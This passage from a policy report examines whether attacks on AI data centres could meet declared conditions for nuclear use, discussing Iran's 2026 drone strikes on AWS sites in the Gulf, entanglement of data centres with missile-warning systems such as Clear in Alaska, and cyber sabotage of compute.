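Critics reply that the threat deters little because few people believe it. American officials came close to agreeing in the 2022 review, where they acknowledged circumstances in which "the threat of a nuclear response may not be credible". Colby argues for regional options because he fears that a president would refuse to carry out the existing ones. The prospect of conventional retaliation probably provides nearly all the deterrence against a limited strike, so the ambiguity adds very little.

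A vague threat can also give a president a new reason to use nuclear weapons. If the president hints at nuclear retaliation and the enemy attacks anyway, a conventional response may make later threats less believable. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this a commitment trap in 2000, when he wrote about American threats over chemical and biological attacks. Hints about AI infrastructure would create the same trap.

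A Chinese officer could also misread US policy. After reading "Superintelligence Strategy", the officer might conclude that influential Americans regard strikes on remote data centres as a normal part of deterrence. The officer might then find nothing about infrastructure in the 2022 review and judge that a large conventional strike would stay safely below the nuclear threshold, while an American president who had the 2018 text in mind might disagree.

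In 2022 the Pentagon warned its planners that the United States might "unknowingly cross a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold for adversary nuclear use". It recommended intelligence work, wargames and talks to reduce that risk. Russian and Chinese planners have at least as much trouble interpreting American wording, because two published US texts differ and the newest review is secret.

Whether the ambiguity of US policy deters an attack depends largely on the attacker's motive. A government that only wants to slow down a competitor has little to gain from a nationwide strike, and even a small risk of nuclear war should discourage it. A government that believes American superintelligence would end its independence might accept a considerable risk, as Yudkowsky thinks governments should when superintelligence threatens everyone. Ambiguity is least likely to deter the second government, which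 also has the strongest motive to attack.

American officials could reduce the danger of misreading without publishing a list. They could tell their Chinese and Russian counterparts privately that they would treat a massed conventional attack on data centres and the power grid as a strategic attack, without specifying how they would respond. The Biden administration complained in 2022 that it had made little progress with China on such talks. Trump's officials could try again in the dialogue agreed in Shenzhen, though they would first have to agree among themselves on what a strategic attack is.

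## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at targets in neighbouring states. Early the next morning, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Debris from another drone strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. It is unclear whether that drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

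The data centres that Iran struck belonged to an American company but stood in two US partner countries, whereas the Yandex sites that Ukraine hit in October were in Russia, their owner's home country. The Iranian attacks therefore bear on a part of US nuclear policy that a strike on Texas would not.

### What Amazon lost

AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf failed for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Amazon's services in the UAE were still disrupted on 11 March.

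The full loss became clear only on 15 September, when AWS announced that it could not restore data held solely in one of its three UAE availability zones, each a group of one or more data centres with its own power supply. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved their operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. A few cheap drones had put part of a cloud region out of action for more than six months, but customers with copies in other countries could recover.

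On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls much of the country's missile force, claimed that it had struck Bahrain again and destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* treats the hit as fact, but neither Amazon nor the two governments confirmed it. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no sign of new damage on Amazon's status page, though a second strike might have made little visible difference because Amazon's Bahrain region was already down.

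The attacks do not seem to have destroyed any capacity for training frontier AI models. The two AWS regions opened in 2019 and 2022 and mainly served ordinary cloud customers. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) describes the damaged sites as "non-AI" data centres. Amazon has not published a list of the lost hardware, which may have included some AI chips, but nobody has reported that a major training run stopped.

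### Iran's reasons

Iranian state television said the IRGC carried out the March strikes "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that the laws of war require an attacker to establish that role before it fires. According to the legal site Lawfare, Iran also argued that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

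The claim may be true but is unproven. Amazon is one of four companies with a contract to supply cloud computing to the US armed forces, which have used AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. However, American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official approves an exception. The US military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

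The United States was also poorly placed to argue that data centres should be off limits. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Iran on 5 March. Six days later a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the IRGC and the regular army.

Iran's later reasons had less to do with what particular data centres were used for. On 11 March a news outlet close to the IRGC published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including five sites run by AWS and five by Microsoft. On 31 March the IRGC threatened 18 companies that it accused of helping "terrorist operations" against Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports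 that Iranian media presented the July attack as retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. None of these reasons resembles the fear of a rival's superintelligence that drives MAIM.

### Threats against Stargate UAE

On 3 April an IRGC general released a video showing satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. The general threatened to strike the campus if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination works. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, and the partners had expected to switch on the first 200 MW in 2026, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

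The threats continued after large-scale fighting died down. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region if the fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). An IRGC official said that Iran could also target seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz. Cutting them could make a Gulf AI campus less useful to foreign customers even if its servers were undamaged, although operators could send some traffic over land.

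Rezaei went further on CNN on 30 November, saying that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" and that attacks on data centres could cause the greatest economic crisis of the century (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He also said that "this time" Iran would target AI data centres as well, which suggests that he did not regard the sites hit in March as AI facilities.

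Iran has no nuclear weapons to deter another American attack, so it is threatening valuable property instead. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to press Trump not to restart the war (*Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Rezaei probably exaggerates what Iran could achieve. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) notes that Rezaei gave no evidence for destruction on that scale and that Gulf states have shown they can intercept incoming weapons. Even the complete Stargate UAE campus would equal only about 5 or 6% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, and the first 200 MW would be about 1%. Investors could still panic over a smaller loss, and Rezaei seems to be counting on that.

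The threat has affected planning in the Gulf. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, reports that the UAE is considering splitting the campus into dispersed sites with air defences and underground protection. There is less evidence that the threat has restrained Washington. Trump's stated reason on 29 November for holding off any new attack on Iran was unrelated to data centres. He said Israel should first have a stable government.

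### How Washington responded

No American official appears to have publicly treated the loss of computing power as a reason to escalate or connected it with nuclear weapons. By contrast, on 18 March, after Iran hit a gas facility in Qatar, Trump threatened to "massively blow up" Iran's entire South Pars gas field if Iran attacked Qatar again. The Washington Examiner's *Iran’s attacks on Gulf States have put them in US ‘orbit’* quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, saying he was proud to be defending the Gulf states. He named the countries but did not mention the American companies with property there.

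The US military also did not mention data centres when it explained a later raid. On 29 July, eight days after the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, American forces struck dozens of IRGC targets. *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, describes the raid as a response to attempted missile attacks on US forces the day before. It says the broader aim was to reduce threats to American forces, commercial shipping and neighbouring Gulf countries. A strike in Bahrain could count as a threat to a Gulf country.

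In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to go much further and adopt a clear policy that an attack on critical American companies' assets is an attack on the United States. She would leave the companies unnamed and meet the first test of the policy "with decisive force". Her proposal is good evidence that the United States had no such declared policy in March.

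Adopting Harding's policy would also have been a large commitment. Iran's list of 29 targets included offices and cloud sites in four countries, and the president would have had to retaliate for an attack on any of them or look weak. Harding does not discuss nuclear weapons. But if the US government declared that an attack on a data centre in Bahrain was an attack on the United States, foreign officials could reasonably ask whether US nuclear policy covered the data centre too.

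American silence about compute is harder to interpret than Russian silence after Sasovo. The United States had started fighting Iran for other reasons the day before the first strikes on the data centres, so it did not need to decide whether the loss of two data centres justified a war. The strikes also cannot show whether American ambiguity would deter a similar attack in peacetime, because Iran was already under attack and had less to lose by hitting back.

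### An American, Emirati or corporate interest

US nuclear policy covers the vital interests of allies and partners as well as American ones. American ownership does little by itself to make a data centre in Abu Dhabi a vital interest. The tanker *Texaco Caribbean* hit a mine in 1987, and in 2003 the International Court of Justice held that an attack on the ship was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned it, because it was not flying the American flag. The case was about self-defence, not nuclear policy, but the reasoning fits a commercial building on Emirati land fairly well.

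Amazon could also absorb the loss. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and promised to replace the damaged equipment. Harding suggests that the government might act as a backup insurer if policies exclude acts of war. Covering the financial damage would be a more proportionate response to the March strikes than a military guarantee.

The host country has a stronger claim, because drones that hit a building in the UAE violate Emirati territory whoever owns it. Washington's obligations after such an attack depend on the country. Trump declared in an October 2025 executive order that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security. The UAE, designated a "major defense partner" by Washington in 2024, does not appear to have a similar public promise. Bahrain has a 2023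 agreement with the United States under which the two governments consult after an attack.

Even the Qatari order does not mention nuclear weapons, and a threat to security is a much lower bar than an extreme circumstance. The outages in March were disruptive, but the Emirati government and most of the economy kept functioning. The United States could call the UAE's survival a vital interest of a partner without saying the same of every data centre whose failure interrupts services such as taxi payments.

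The best argument for an American interest in the data centres rests on what the computers do. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* describes how slow permits and crowded power grids in the United States push American companies to build abroad. When the United States and the UAE announced their AI campus in 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it a milestone towards Trump's vision of American dominance in AI. War on the Rocks' *Data Centers Are the New Military Bases* argues that American-backed data centres now serve some of the purposes that military bases used to serve in the Gulf, by tying partners' technology to American security preferences.

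Stargate UAE would therefore be a more plausible American interest than the AWS sites were, especially if it trained a leading American model. The case for calling it a vital interest would still be weak, because most American compute is in the United States. Destroying it would remove less computing capacity than the limited strike on Abilene and New Carlisle considered earlier, and it would not be an attack on American soil. The case could become stronger if companies put a large share of their most advanced systems in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments could become dependencies that are very costly or impossible to reverse.

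American officials also have a reason not to emphasise this interest. Rezaei's threat works only if Gulf data centres matter enormously to the United States, and Iran would take any American statement that they are vital as confirmation that it had chosen the right target.

### Iran and the American assurance

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has no nuclear weapons, so the American assurance protects it if Iran meets its non-proliferation obligations.

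On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to have such agreements, so that the agency can check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nineteen countries voted for the finding, three voted against and eleven abstained. Iran's government rejected the finding as political.

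The American promise requires a state to meet its safeguards obligations, so incomplete answers to inspectors could disqualify Iran, although it could argue that they are not the same as building a bomb, which it denies doing. Washington has also treated Iran as an exception for years. When the Obama administration published the promise in its current form in 2010, Robert Gates, then defence secretary, warned Iran and North Korea that "all options are on the table" for states that broke the rules. Iran would be unwise to rely on the promise, and would lose any claim to it if it left the treaty, as Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to do.

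Iran's exclusion from the assurance does not make it a likely nuclear target. The damage to three cloud sites fell far short of the declared conditions for nuclear use. Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States also planned to deter Iranian aggression with superior non-nuclear forces as long as Iran had no nuclear weapons. The 2018 review left more room for a nuclear response. In it, the United States warned Iran that it would defeat any non-nuclear strategic attack on itself, its allies or its partners, and would make Iran lose more than it gained, without specifying how.

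The United States made no nuclear threat over the data centres. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain this, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat would have been far out of proportion to the damage, and American aircraft were already bombing Iran with conventional weapons. The same would probably be true if Iran destroyed the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

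## Data centres that serve nuclear forces or stand beside them

A limited strike on an ordinary commercial data centre would be very unlikely to meet any declared condition for nuclear use. That could change if the building also processed radar data for missile warning. Losing it might leave the victim less able to detect a nuclear attack, and the victim's leaders would have to guess whether the attacker had intended to weaken their missile warning or only to stop an AI project.

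### Entanglement

Specialists use "entanglement" to mean the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement*, a volume of Russian and Chinese research, applies the word to missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, to nuclear and conventional forces that share support structures, and to non-nuclear threats against nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. A data centre could support both kinds of forces, and an enemy could easily destroy it with conventional weapons.

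The best-known account is by James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018) concentrates on the satellites, radars, transmitters and aircraft that governments use to detect attacks and send orders. American early-warning satellites look for nuclear attacks and also alert defences against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars can track objects in space, which might help Russia attack American satellites. Less is known about China's systems, but its air-defence radars help protect both nuclear and conventional forces.

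Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that is meant to weaken an enemy's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear ones. Bombing a data centre to stop a training run might not be aimed at military operations at all, but it could weaken the victim's nuclear forces in the same way.

A commercial data centre could become entangled with nuclear forces if they run software on it, share its power supply or communications, or are located next to it. Proximity alone matters less, since a strike that hit only the server halls would leave the nuclear forces unharmed. However, a missile could miss and hit those forces, and the people under attack would not know in advance where it would land.

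### From the attacker's aim to the defender's fear

An attacker might use conventional missiles only to stop a training run. The defender's sensors would show missiles heading for a site that its nuclear forces use, but not what the warheads contain or which building is the target. When the missiles land, a command post may lose some data, or a radar may switch to backup power. Officers would then have to infer the attacker's purpose from the damage. They would have lost part of their ability to detect or answer a nuclear attack, which an enemy preparing such an attack would want to destroy first.

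Acton describes three ways this could lead to escalation. In one, misinterpreted warning, the defender mistakes the strike for preparation for nuclear use. His example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* is Russia attacking American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through defences in Europe. "But from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war," he says.

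Escalation can also happen when the defender judges the attacker's purpose correctly. American strategy aims to limit damage to the country in a nuclear war, partly by finding mobile missiles and intercepting warheads in flight. If a conventional attack were destroying the systems needed for this, US leaders might fear that they could no longer limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. Acton calls this the closing of the "damage-limitation window".

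He considers crisis instability the most likely danger with Russia and China. Their leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them and that attacks on their missiles would follow. They could then move mobile launchers out of their bases for safety, which Washington could mistake for preparation to fire.

Acton expects any of these to lead first to nuclear threats or further conventional strikes, and does not think a nuclear launch is the most likely result. Such threats or strikes could still be dangerous, because a government that has threatened nuclear use over an attack on a radar has to decide what to do if the attacks continue.

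### Whether leaders would really escalate

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that this theory is weak because it depends on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. Leaders rarely face only those two options, and starting a nuclear war is usually much worse than the alternatives. Kroenig and Massa also found no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which an attack on dual-use systems led to nuclear use. They recommend that the United States keep such systems on its target lists.

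The argument about incentives is convincing for a single strike, because a president who has lost one data centre but still has submarines at sea gains nothing by launching at once. The historical evidence is weaker than it seems, because the superpowers never bombed each other's warning systems during the Cold War, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991.

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence, and it mostly supports Kroenig and Massa. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time listed attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation among its conditions for nuclear use. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to that attack or to the one on its bombers a year later. However, Russian officers would have much more reason to fear losing a radar to the United States or China, because either could follow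 up with a nuclear strike.

### What the nuclear clauses cover

| Policy | What it protects | Site that processes warning data | Site that only stands nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, paragraph 19(c) | Critical sites whose loss would make nuclear retaliation break down | Met only if Russia could not retaliate properly without it | Not met unless the strike also disables a critical site |
| United States, 2018 | Nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems | Names this type of target | Not named as a nuclear target |
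| United States, 2022 | No named targets | Depends on the consequences | Depends on the consequences |
| China, published pledge | No exceptions | Excludes nuclear use | Excludes nuclear use |
| China, reported exception | Nuclear forces | Doubtful | Does not apply unless nuclear forces are hit |

Under Russia's paragraph 19(c), much depends on whether the site has a substitute. Losing one of several copies of Russia's warning data would cause little disruption, but losing a site that carried launch orders with no other route could meet the condition even if nobody died. Russia has several ways to send orders to its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so it would be hard to show that one building was indispensable. But Putin would make that judgement, and an attacker would not know what information he had.

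The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review covers a data centre that nuclear forces share with other users more clearly than any other declared policy does. It says that the United States could consider a nuclear response to attacks on nuclear "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". A rented server that merged radar tracks for the warning system would plausibly be part of such a capability. The attack would have to be "significant" and "strategic", but it would not have to prevent retaliation.

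In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) believes the United States had never made this threat explicitly before and thinks it was a mistake. A nuclear reply might make sense if warning systems had only a nuclear purpose, because an enemy would then attack them only to prepare for nuclear war. But many of them also support conventional operations, so an enemy could attack them for conventional military reasons. A nuclear response to the loss of some satellites, with nobody killed, would be so disproportionate that Moscow and Beijing might not believe the threat. The same objection applies to a strike on a data centre, which might kill dozens of people.

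Some Chinese officials have reportedly described in private an exception for conventional attacks on nuclear forces, which could cover missiles in their silos. No Chinese official is known to have extended it to data centres, though American analysts have. Kroenig and Massa quote the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who wrote in 2012 that strikes on China's command nodes "and supporting infrastructure" might look to Beijing like an attack on its ability to retaliate. He thought that even a China that generally kept its no-first-use pledge might then use nuclear weapons. His prediction is about how China might act out of fear in wartime, and it isn't evidence of Chinese policy.

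### AI in nuclear command and warning

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Arms Control Association, 2025). He considers indirect use "all but certain" because so many other systems supply information to the nuclear ones. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and far more conventional networks and sensors connect to them or could.

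The most detailed public survey is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2026. Most of its American examples are some distance from a launch decision. They include diagnostics, aircraft maintenance, management of the warhead stockpile and the national laboratories' use of OpenAI's models. Saalman reports that China uses AI in radars and early-warning platforms to support decisions and situational awareness. These uses are closer to the point at which a government decides whether it is under attack, but the evidence for them comes largely from technical and media reports because Beijing publishes little.

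Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that China's 2025 white paper returned to a vaguer phrase about "relevant weapon systems".

Russia's practice is harder to document, and Saalman's survey does not cover it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, and Russia is believed to have kept it. But Perimeter dates from the 1980s and does not need a modern AI data centre.

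Chinese research on missile warning gives the clearest reason to think computing centres could become critical. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radars, to confirm an incoming missile. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe Chinese work on using machine learning to combine data from many sensors into one assessment. They think China probably does not require two independent confirmations, though they admit outsiders cannot be very confident about this.

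If China merges its data in this way, the computers that do the merging could matter more than any single radar. Destroying them might deprive Chinese commanders of the merged data they rely on, even if every sensor still worked. This is conjecture, since nothing public shows where such computers are or whether China has backups. A military that cared about missile warning would probably put the computers in a bunker rather than in a commercial data centre.

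Even nuclear forces that use AI may not depend on the site that trained it. A model is a file, so once the armed forces have copied it onto their own machines, they can keep running it after the original data centre is destroyed. The large training sites that worry Hendrycks and his co-authors would therefore be poor targets for an attacker trying to disable nuclear command, and losing them would give the victim less reason to fear a disarming attack. A site that processes live data is different, because destroying it would stop the service.

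AI outside the nuclear command system can also influence nuclear decisions. Shanahan thinks commercial chatbots may pose a more immediate risk than AI inside the system, because analysts use them for assessments that later reach senior leaders. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a recent case in which a chatbot used in US military intelligence falsely reported that a Chinese cargo ship's manifest listed nuclear weapons, and commanders almost sent a team to seize the ship. Destroying the chatbot's data centre would not have affected American nuclear forces.

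### Commercial computing in the armed forces

Amazon, which already supplies cloud computing to the US armed forces, has chosen the weapons company Anduril as its preferred national security provider for mobile data centres that would bring computing close to the front line, Novelly (2026) reports in *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*. The satellite company Viasat has a $115 million order for an operations centre for the Pentagon's Space Data Network, which will support the planned Golden Dome missile shield, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon launching mission operations center for Space Data Network*.

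None of this shows that a commercial data centre processes nuclear warning data. Golden Dome is the most likely way for that to happen, because missile defences and the officers who warn the president both need data on where incoming missiles are. An attacker who destroyed a computing site to weaken missile defences might also disrupt the president's warning of a nuclear attack.

### Data centres on military and nuclear land

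The overlap in location is easier to document. The US government is inviting companies to build AI data centres on its own land, though most of these projects are still in bidding or negotiation.

| Place | Status | Nuclear connection |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas, and Dugway, Utah | Army chose developers for exclusive talks in March 2026 | None known |
| Nine other Army bases | Bids due by 18 January 2027 | None is a nuclear missile or bomber base |
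| Clear Space Force Station, Alaska | Air Force offered land in April 2026 | Missile-warning radars |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Developer chosen for lease talks in July 2026 | Supplies tritium for warheads |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Energy Department is not accepting the proposals it sought | Makes uranium parts for warheads |
| A former enrichment plant in Kentucky | AI data centre and gas complex planned | Enriched uranium in the Cold War |

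The nuclear-weapons sites in the table make or once made materials for weapons. Bombing them would not stop the United States from detecting an attack or launching a missile that day, so they are a poor fit for the clauses on command and warning. Savannah River would still be an alarming target, because an enemy who wanted to destroy only a data centre there would be firing missiles into a complex that handles radioactive material for nuclear weapons. The agency that runs the American warhead programme chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the site, with 2 gigawatts of dedicated power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). That could supply a larger data centre than Colossus 2, the biggest in Epoch AI's data.

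At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the Energy Department is scaling back data-centre investment and has turned its attention to sites in Ohio and Kentucky, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The Kentucky plan would convert a Cold War uranium plant, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), so the site's nuclear connection is mainly historical.

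The Army's projects would mix military and commercial systems more closely. The Army wants campuses that combine commercial computing with the processing of sensitive military data, and it will provide land in exchange for computing, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists the nine bases the Army offered in November. For these bases, the Army prefers a data centre with its own power plant and will reject proposals for a data centre alone. A developer must also be able to keep the host base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*).

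That requirement makes the base more resilient in a storm, but in a war, an attacker who bombed the power plant to shut down the AI servers would also destroy the base's emergency power supply. At these nine bases, that would probably hurt only conventional forces. At a base with nuclear forces or warning radars, the same arrangement would link them to the data centre through their emergency power, even if they never exchanged any data with it.

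There is less public evidence of shared sites in Russia and China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger and the silo field near Ordos are both in Inner Mongolia, but they are well over a hundred kilometres apart, and there is no public evidence that they share anything.

### A worked example at Clear

Of these plans, the one for Clear Space Force Station comes closest to creating the conditions for a shared-site strike, as defined earlier. The Air Force has offered a total of about 4,700 acres at Clear and two other Alaskan bases, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*. The plan was still active in September, when Herbert (2026) reported in *Forget jets and helicopters* that it could involve up to a dozen data centres.

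Clear has an older radar for missile warning and space surveillance, and a newer one, the Long Range Discrimination Radar. The U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) explains that the newer radar distinguishes warheads from harmless objects and sends the results to the interceptors that defend the United States. Operators in California and Colorado run the newer radar remotely.

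The government may buy computing from the Alaskan data centres but does not have to, according to ClearanceJobs' *Air Force Eyes Arctic AI Boom with New Data Center Push* (2026). Suppose a company builds a large AI campus at Clear and the Space Force rents a small part of it to merge radar and satellite data. A war then starts over Taiwan, and China fires four conventional cruise missiles at the server halls to stop a training run.

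American officers would see missiles approaching a missile-warning base. After the impact they would lose the merged data, and the radars there might lose power. The satellites and the other radars would still work. But if the newer radar went down, the interceptors would be less able to distinguish warheads from decoys, and the president might worry that the country could no longer limit the damage from a nuclear attack.

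Some invented numbers illustrate how a data centre at Clear would affect whether officers concluded from a strike there that a nuclear attack was coming. Assume there is a 1% chance that China is preparing a nuclear attack, and that if it is, there is an 80% chance it will hit Clear first. If China is not preparing one, assume a 2% chance that it would attack the base if it had only radars, and a 20% chance if it also had a valuable data centre.

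| | Radars only | Radars and data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China hits the base | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| Chance, after a hit, that a nuclear attack is coming | 29% | 4% |

The data centre gives China a non-nuclear reason to attack Clear, so a strike there is weaker evidence that a nuclear attack is coming. But the data centre also makes a strike about seven times as likely. The worst outcome would be for China to attack because of the data centre while the officers on duty reasoned as if the base had only radars. They would put the chance of a nuclear attack at 29% when it was actually 4%. That mistake is quite possible, since people who watch for missiles may know little about a commercial tenant's AI projects.

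The 2018 American text would permit a nuclear response to this strike more clearly than to the bombing of Abilene, because it names warning systems. The president would still be very unlikely to order one, because most of the warning network would be intact and conventional weapons could reach Chinese forces. A Chinese planner could recognise the danger of striking Clear, where the radars are public knowledge, but not the danger of striking an ordinary-looking campus in Texas that processed the same data under a secret contract.

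### Using nuclear forces as a shield

If an attacker would hesitate to bomb a data centre beside a warning radar, a government might put one there on purpose. This would be cheap compared with burying the servers, and it could deter an attack even if the attacker barely believed the threat of a nuclear response, because the attacker would also fear an accident.

Public evidence does not show that any government is placing data centres at nuclear bases to shield them from attack. The Air Force says it wants to earn money from unused land, and the Army wants computing and reliable power. Nuclear and conventional systems also shared sites during the Cold War for various reasons (Peczeli and Bahney, 2021). An adversary might still suspect that the bases were meant as a shield, particularly if the largest AI projects moved there.

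A link to nuclear forces can protect a data centre only if the attacker knows about it. A government that hides the link gets no protection but keeps all the danger. If it announces the link, it tells the attacker that one strike could damage both its AI industry and its nuclear warning system, which might make the target more attractive in a serious war. It also exposes its nuclear forces to attacks they would otherwise have avoided. For a country like the United States, whose warning network has little redundancy, these risks outweigh the protection. Acton wrote in 2018 that the country would soon depend on just six satellites to detect an attack.

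Shared sites would also undermine the inspections that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. A government might let foreign inspectors into a commercial campus to check that nobody was training a dangerous model. It would be far less willing to let them into a building that handled missile-warning data, and its refusal would look much like an attempt to hide a superintelligence project.

### Declaring them separate

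Governments could instead keep large AI data centres away from nuclear forces and say so publicly. The American government might declare, for example, that no commercial AI campus carries nuclear warning data or launch orders. An attacker who believed this would be less likely to start a nuclear crisis by accident, and American officers would have less reason to interpret a strike on such a campus as the start of a nuclear attack.

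Such a declaration could make the data centres safer for an attacker to bomb, because it would remove some of the doubt about a nuclear response. But that doubt probably adds little protection against a limited strike, and the government could keep its general wording about extreme circumstances for a nationwide strike.

Verification is harder, because inspectors can see whether a data centre stands next to a radar but cannot easily tell what data its servers handle. A false declaration would be worse than none, because it would invite an attack on a site that nuclear forces secretly needed. Fully separating the systems that already serve both purposes would also be expensive. Acton doubts that the United States could afford two complete command systems, and he would rather spread warning sensors over 20 or 30 satellites, so that losing a few would matter less. The equivalent for data centres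 would be to copy any warning software to several sites, so that no single site is essential.

A more modest step would be to name the sites an enemy should avoid. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. The United States, Russia and China could do something similar for computing sites that support nuclear warning, though each would reveal information it now keeps secret. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, thinks public statements could help warn adversaries about the risks of hitting dual-use systems, provided the language is less bellicose than the American threat of 2018.

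Keeping data centres separate from nuclear forces is easiest now, because most of the planned shared sites do not exist yet. The Army is offering 25-year leases, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* reports that the Air Force has offered up to 50 years at five other bases. Those leases could forbid tenants to process nuclear warning data and require separate power for any radar on the base.

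## Cyberattack and covert sabotage against compute

A government can also use malware or a saboteur to try to stop a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do this long before they consider bombing. Whether such an attack could meet a declared condition for nuclear use depends partly on whether the policy refers to the attacker's weapons or to the damage.

### The Russian, Chinese and American wording

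Russia's clause on critical threats to sovereignty applies only to aggression with conventional weapons. Malware is not a conventional weapon in the ordinary sense, so a cyberattack would fall outside the clause even if it wiped every AI model in Russia. A Russian official could argue that any weapon other than a weapon of mass destruction is conventional. That argument would be weak if the malware spoiled a training run, but stronger if it wrecked power stations as thoroughly as bombs would. A bomb planted by a foreign agent would count as a conventional weapon, but damage to one server hall would not critically threaten Russia's sovereignty.

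Paragraph 19(c), whose Russian wording can cover a cyberattack, would still not apply to a commercial training site, because Russia could retaliate without it.

If malware aimed at an AI project reached a warning system, it could produce false reports of incoming missiles or aircraft. Russian commanders might then believe that an attack had met the conditions for nuclear use when nobody had launched anything.

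China's no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack. The reported exception for conventional attacks on its nuclear forces would not clearly cover malware. In 2022, however, the Pentagon judged more broadly that China might consider nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on those forces or their command, which would include a cyberattack.

American policy leaves the most room for a nuclear response to a cyberattack, because its conditions for nuclear use depend on an attack's effects rather than the weapon used.

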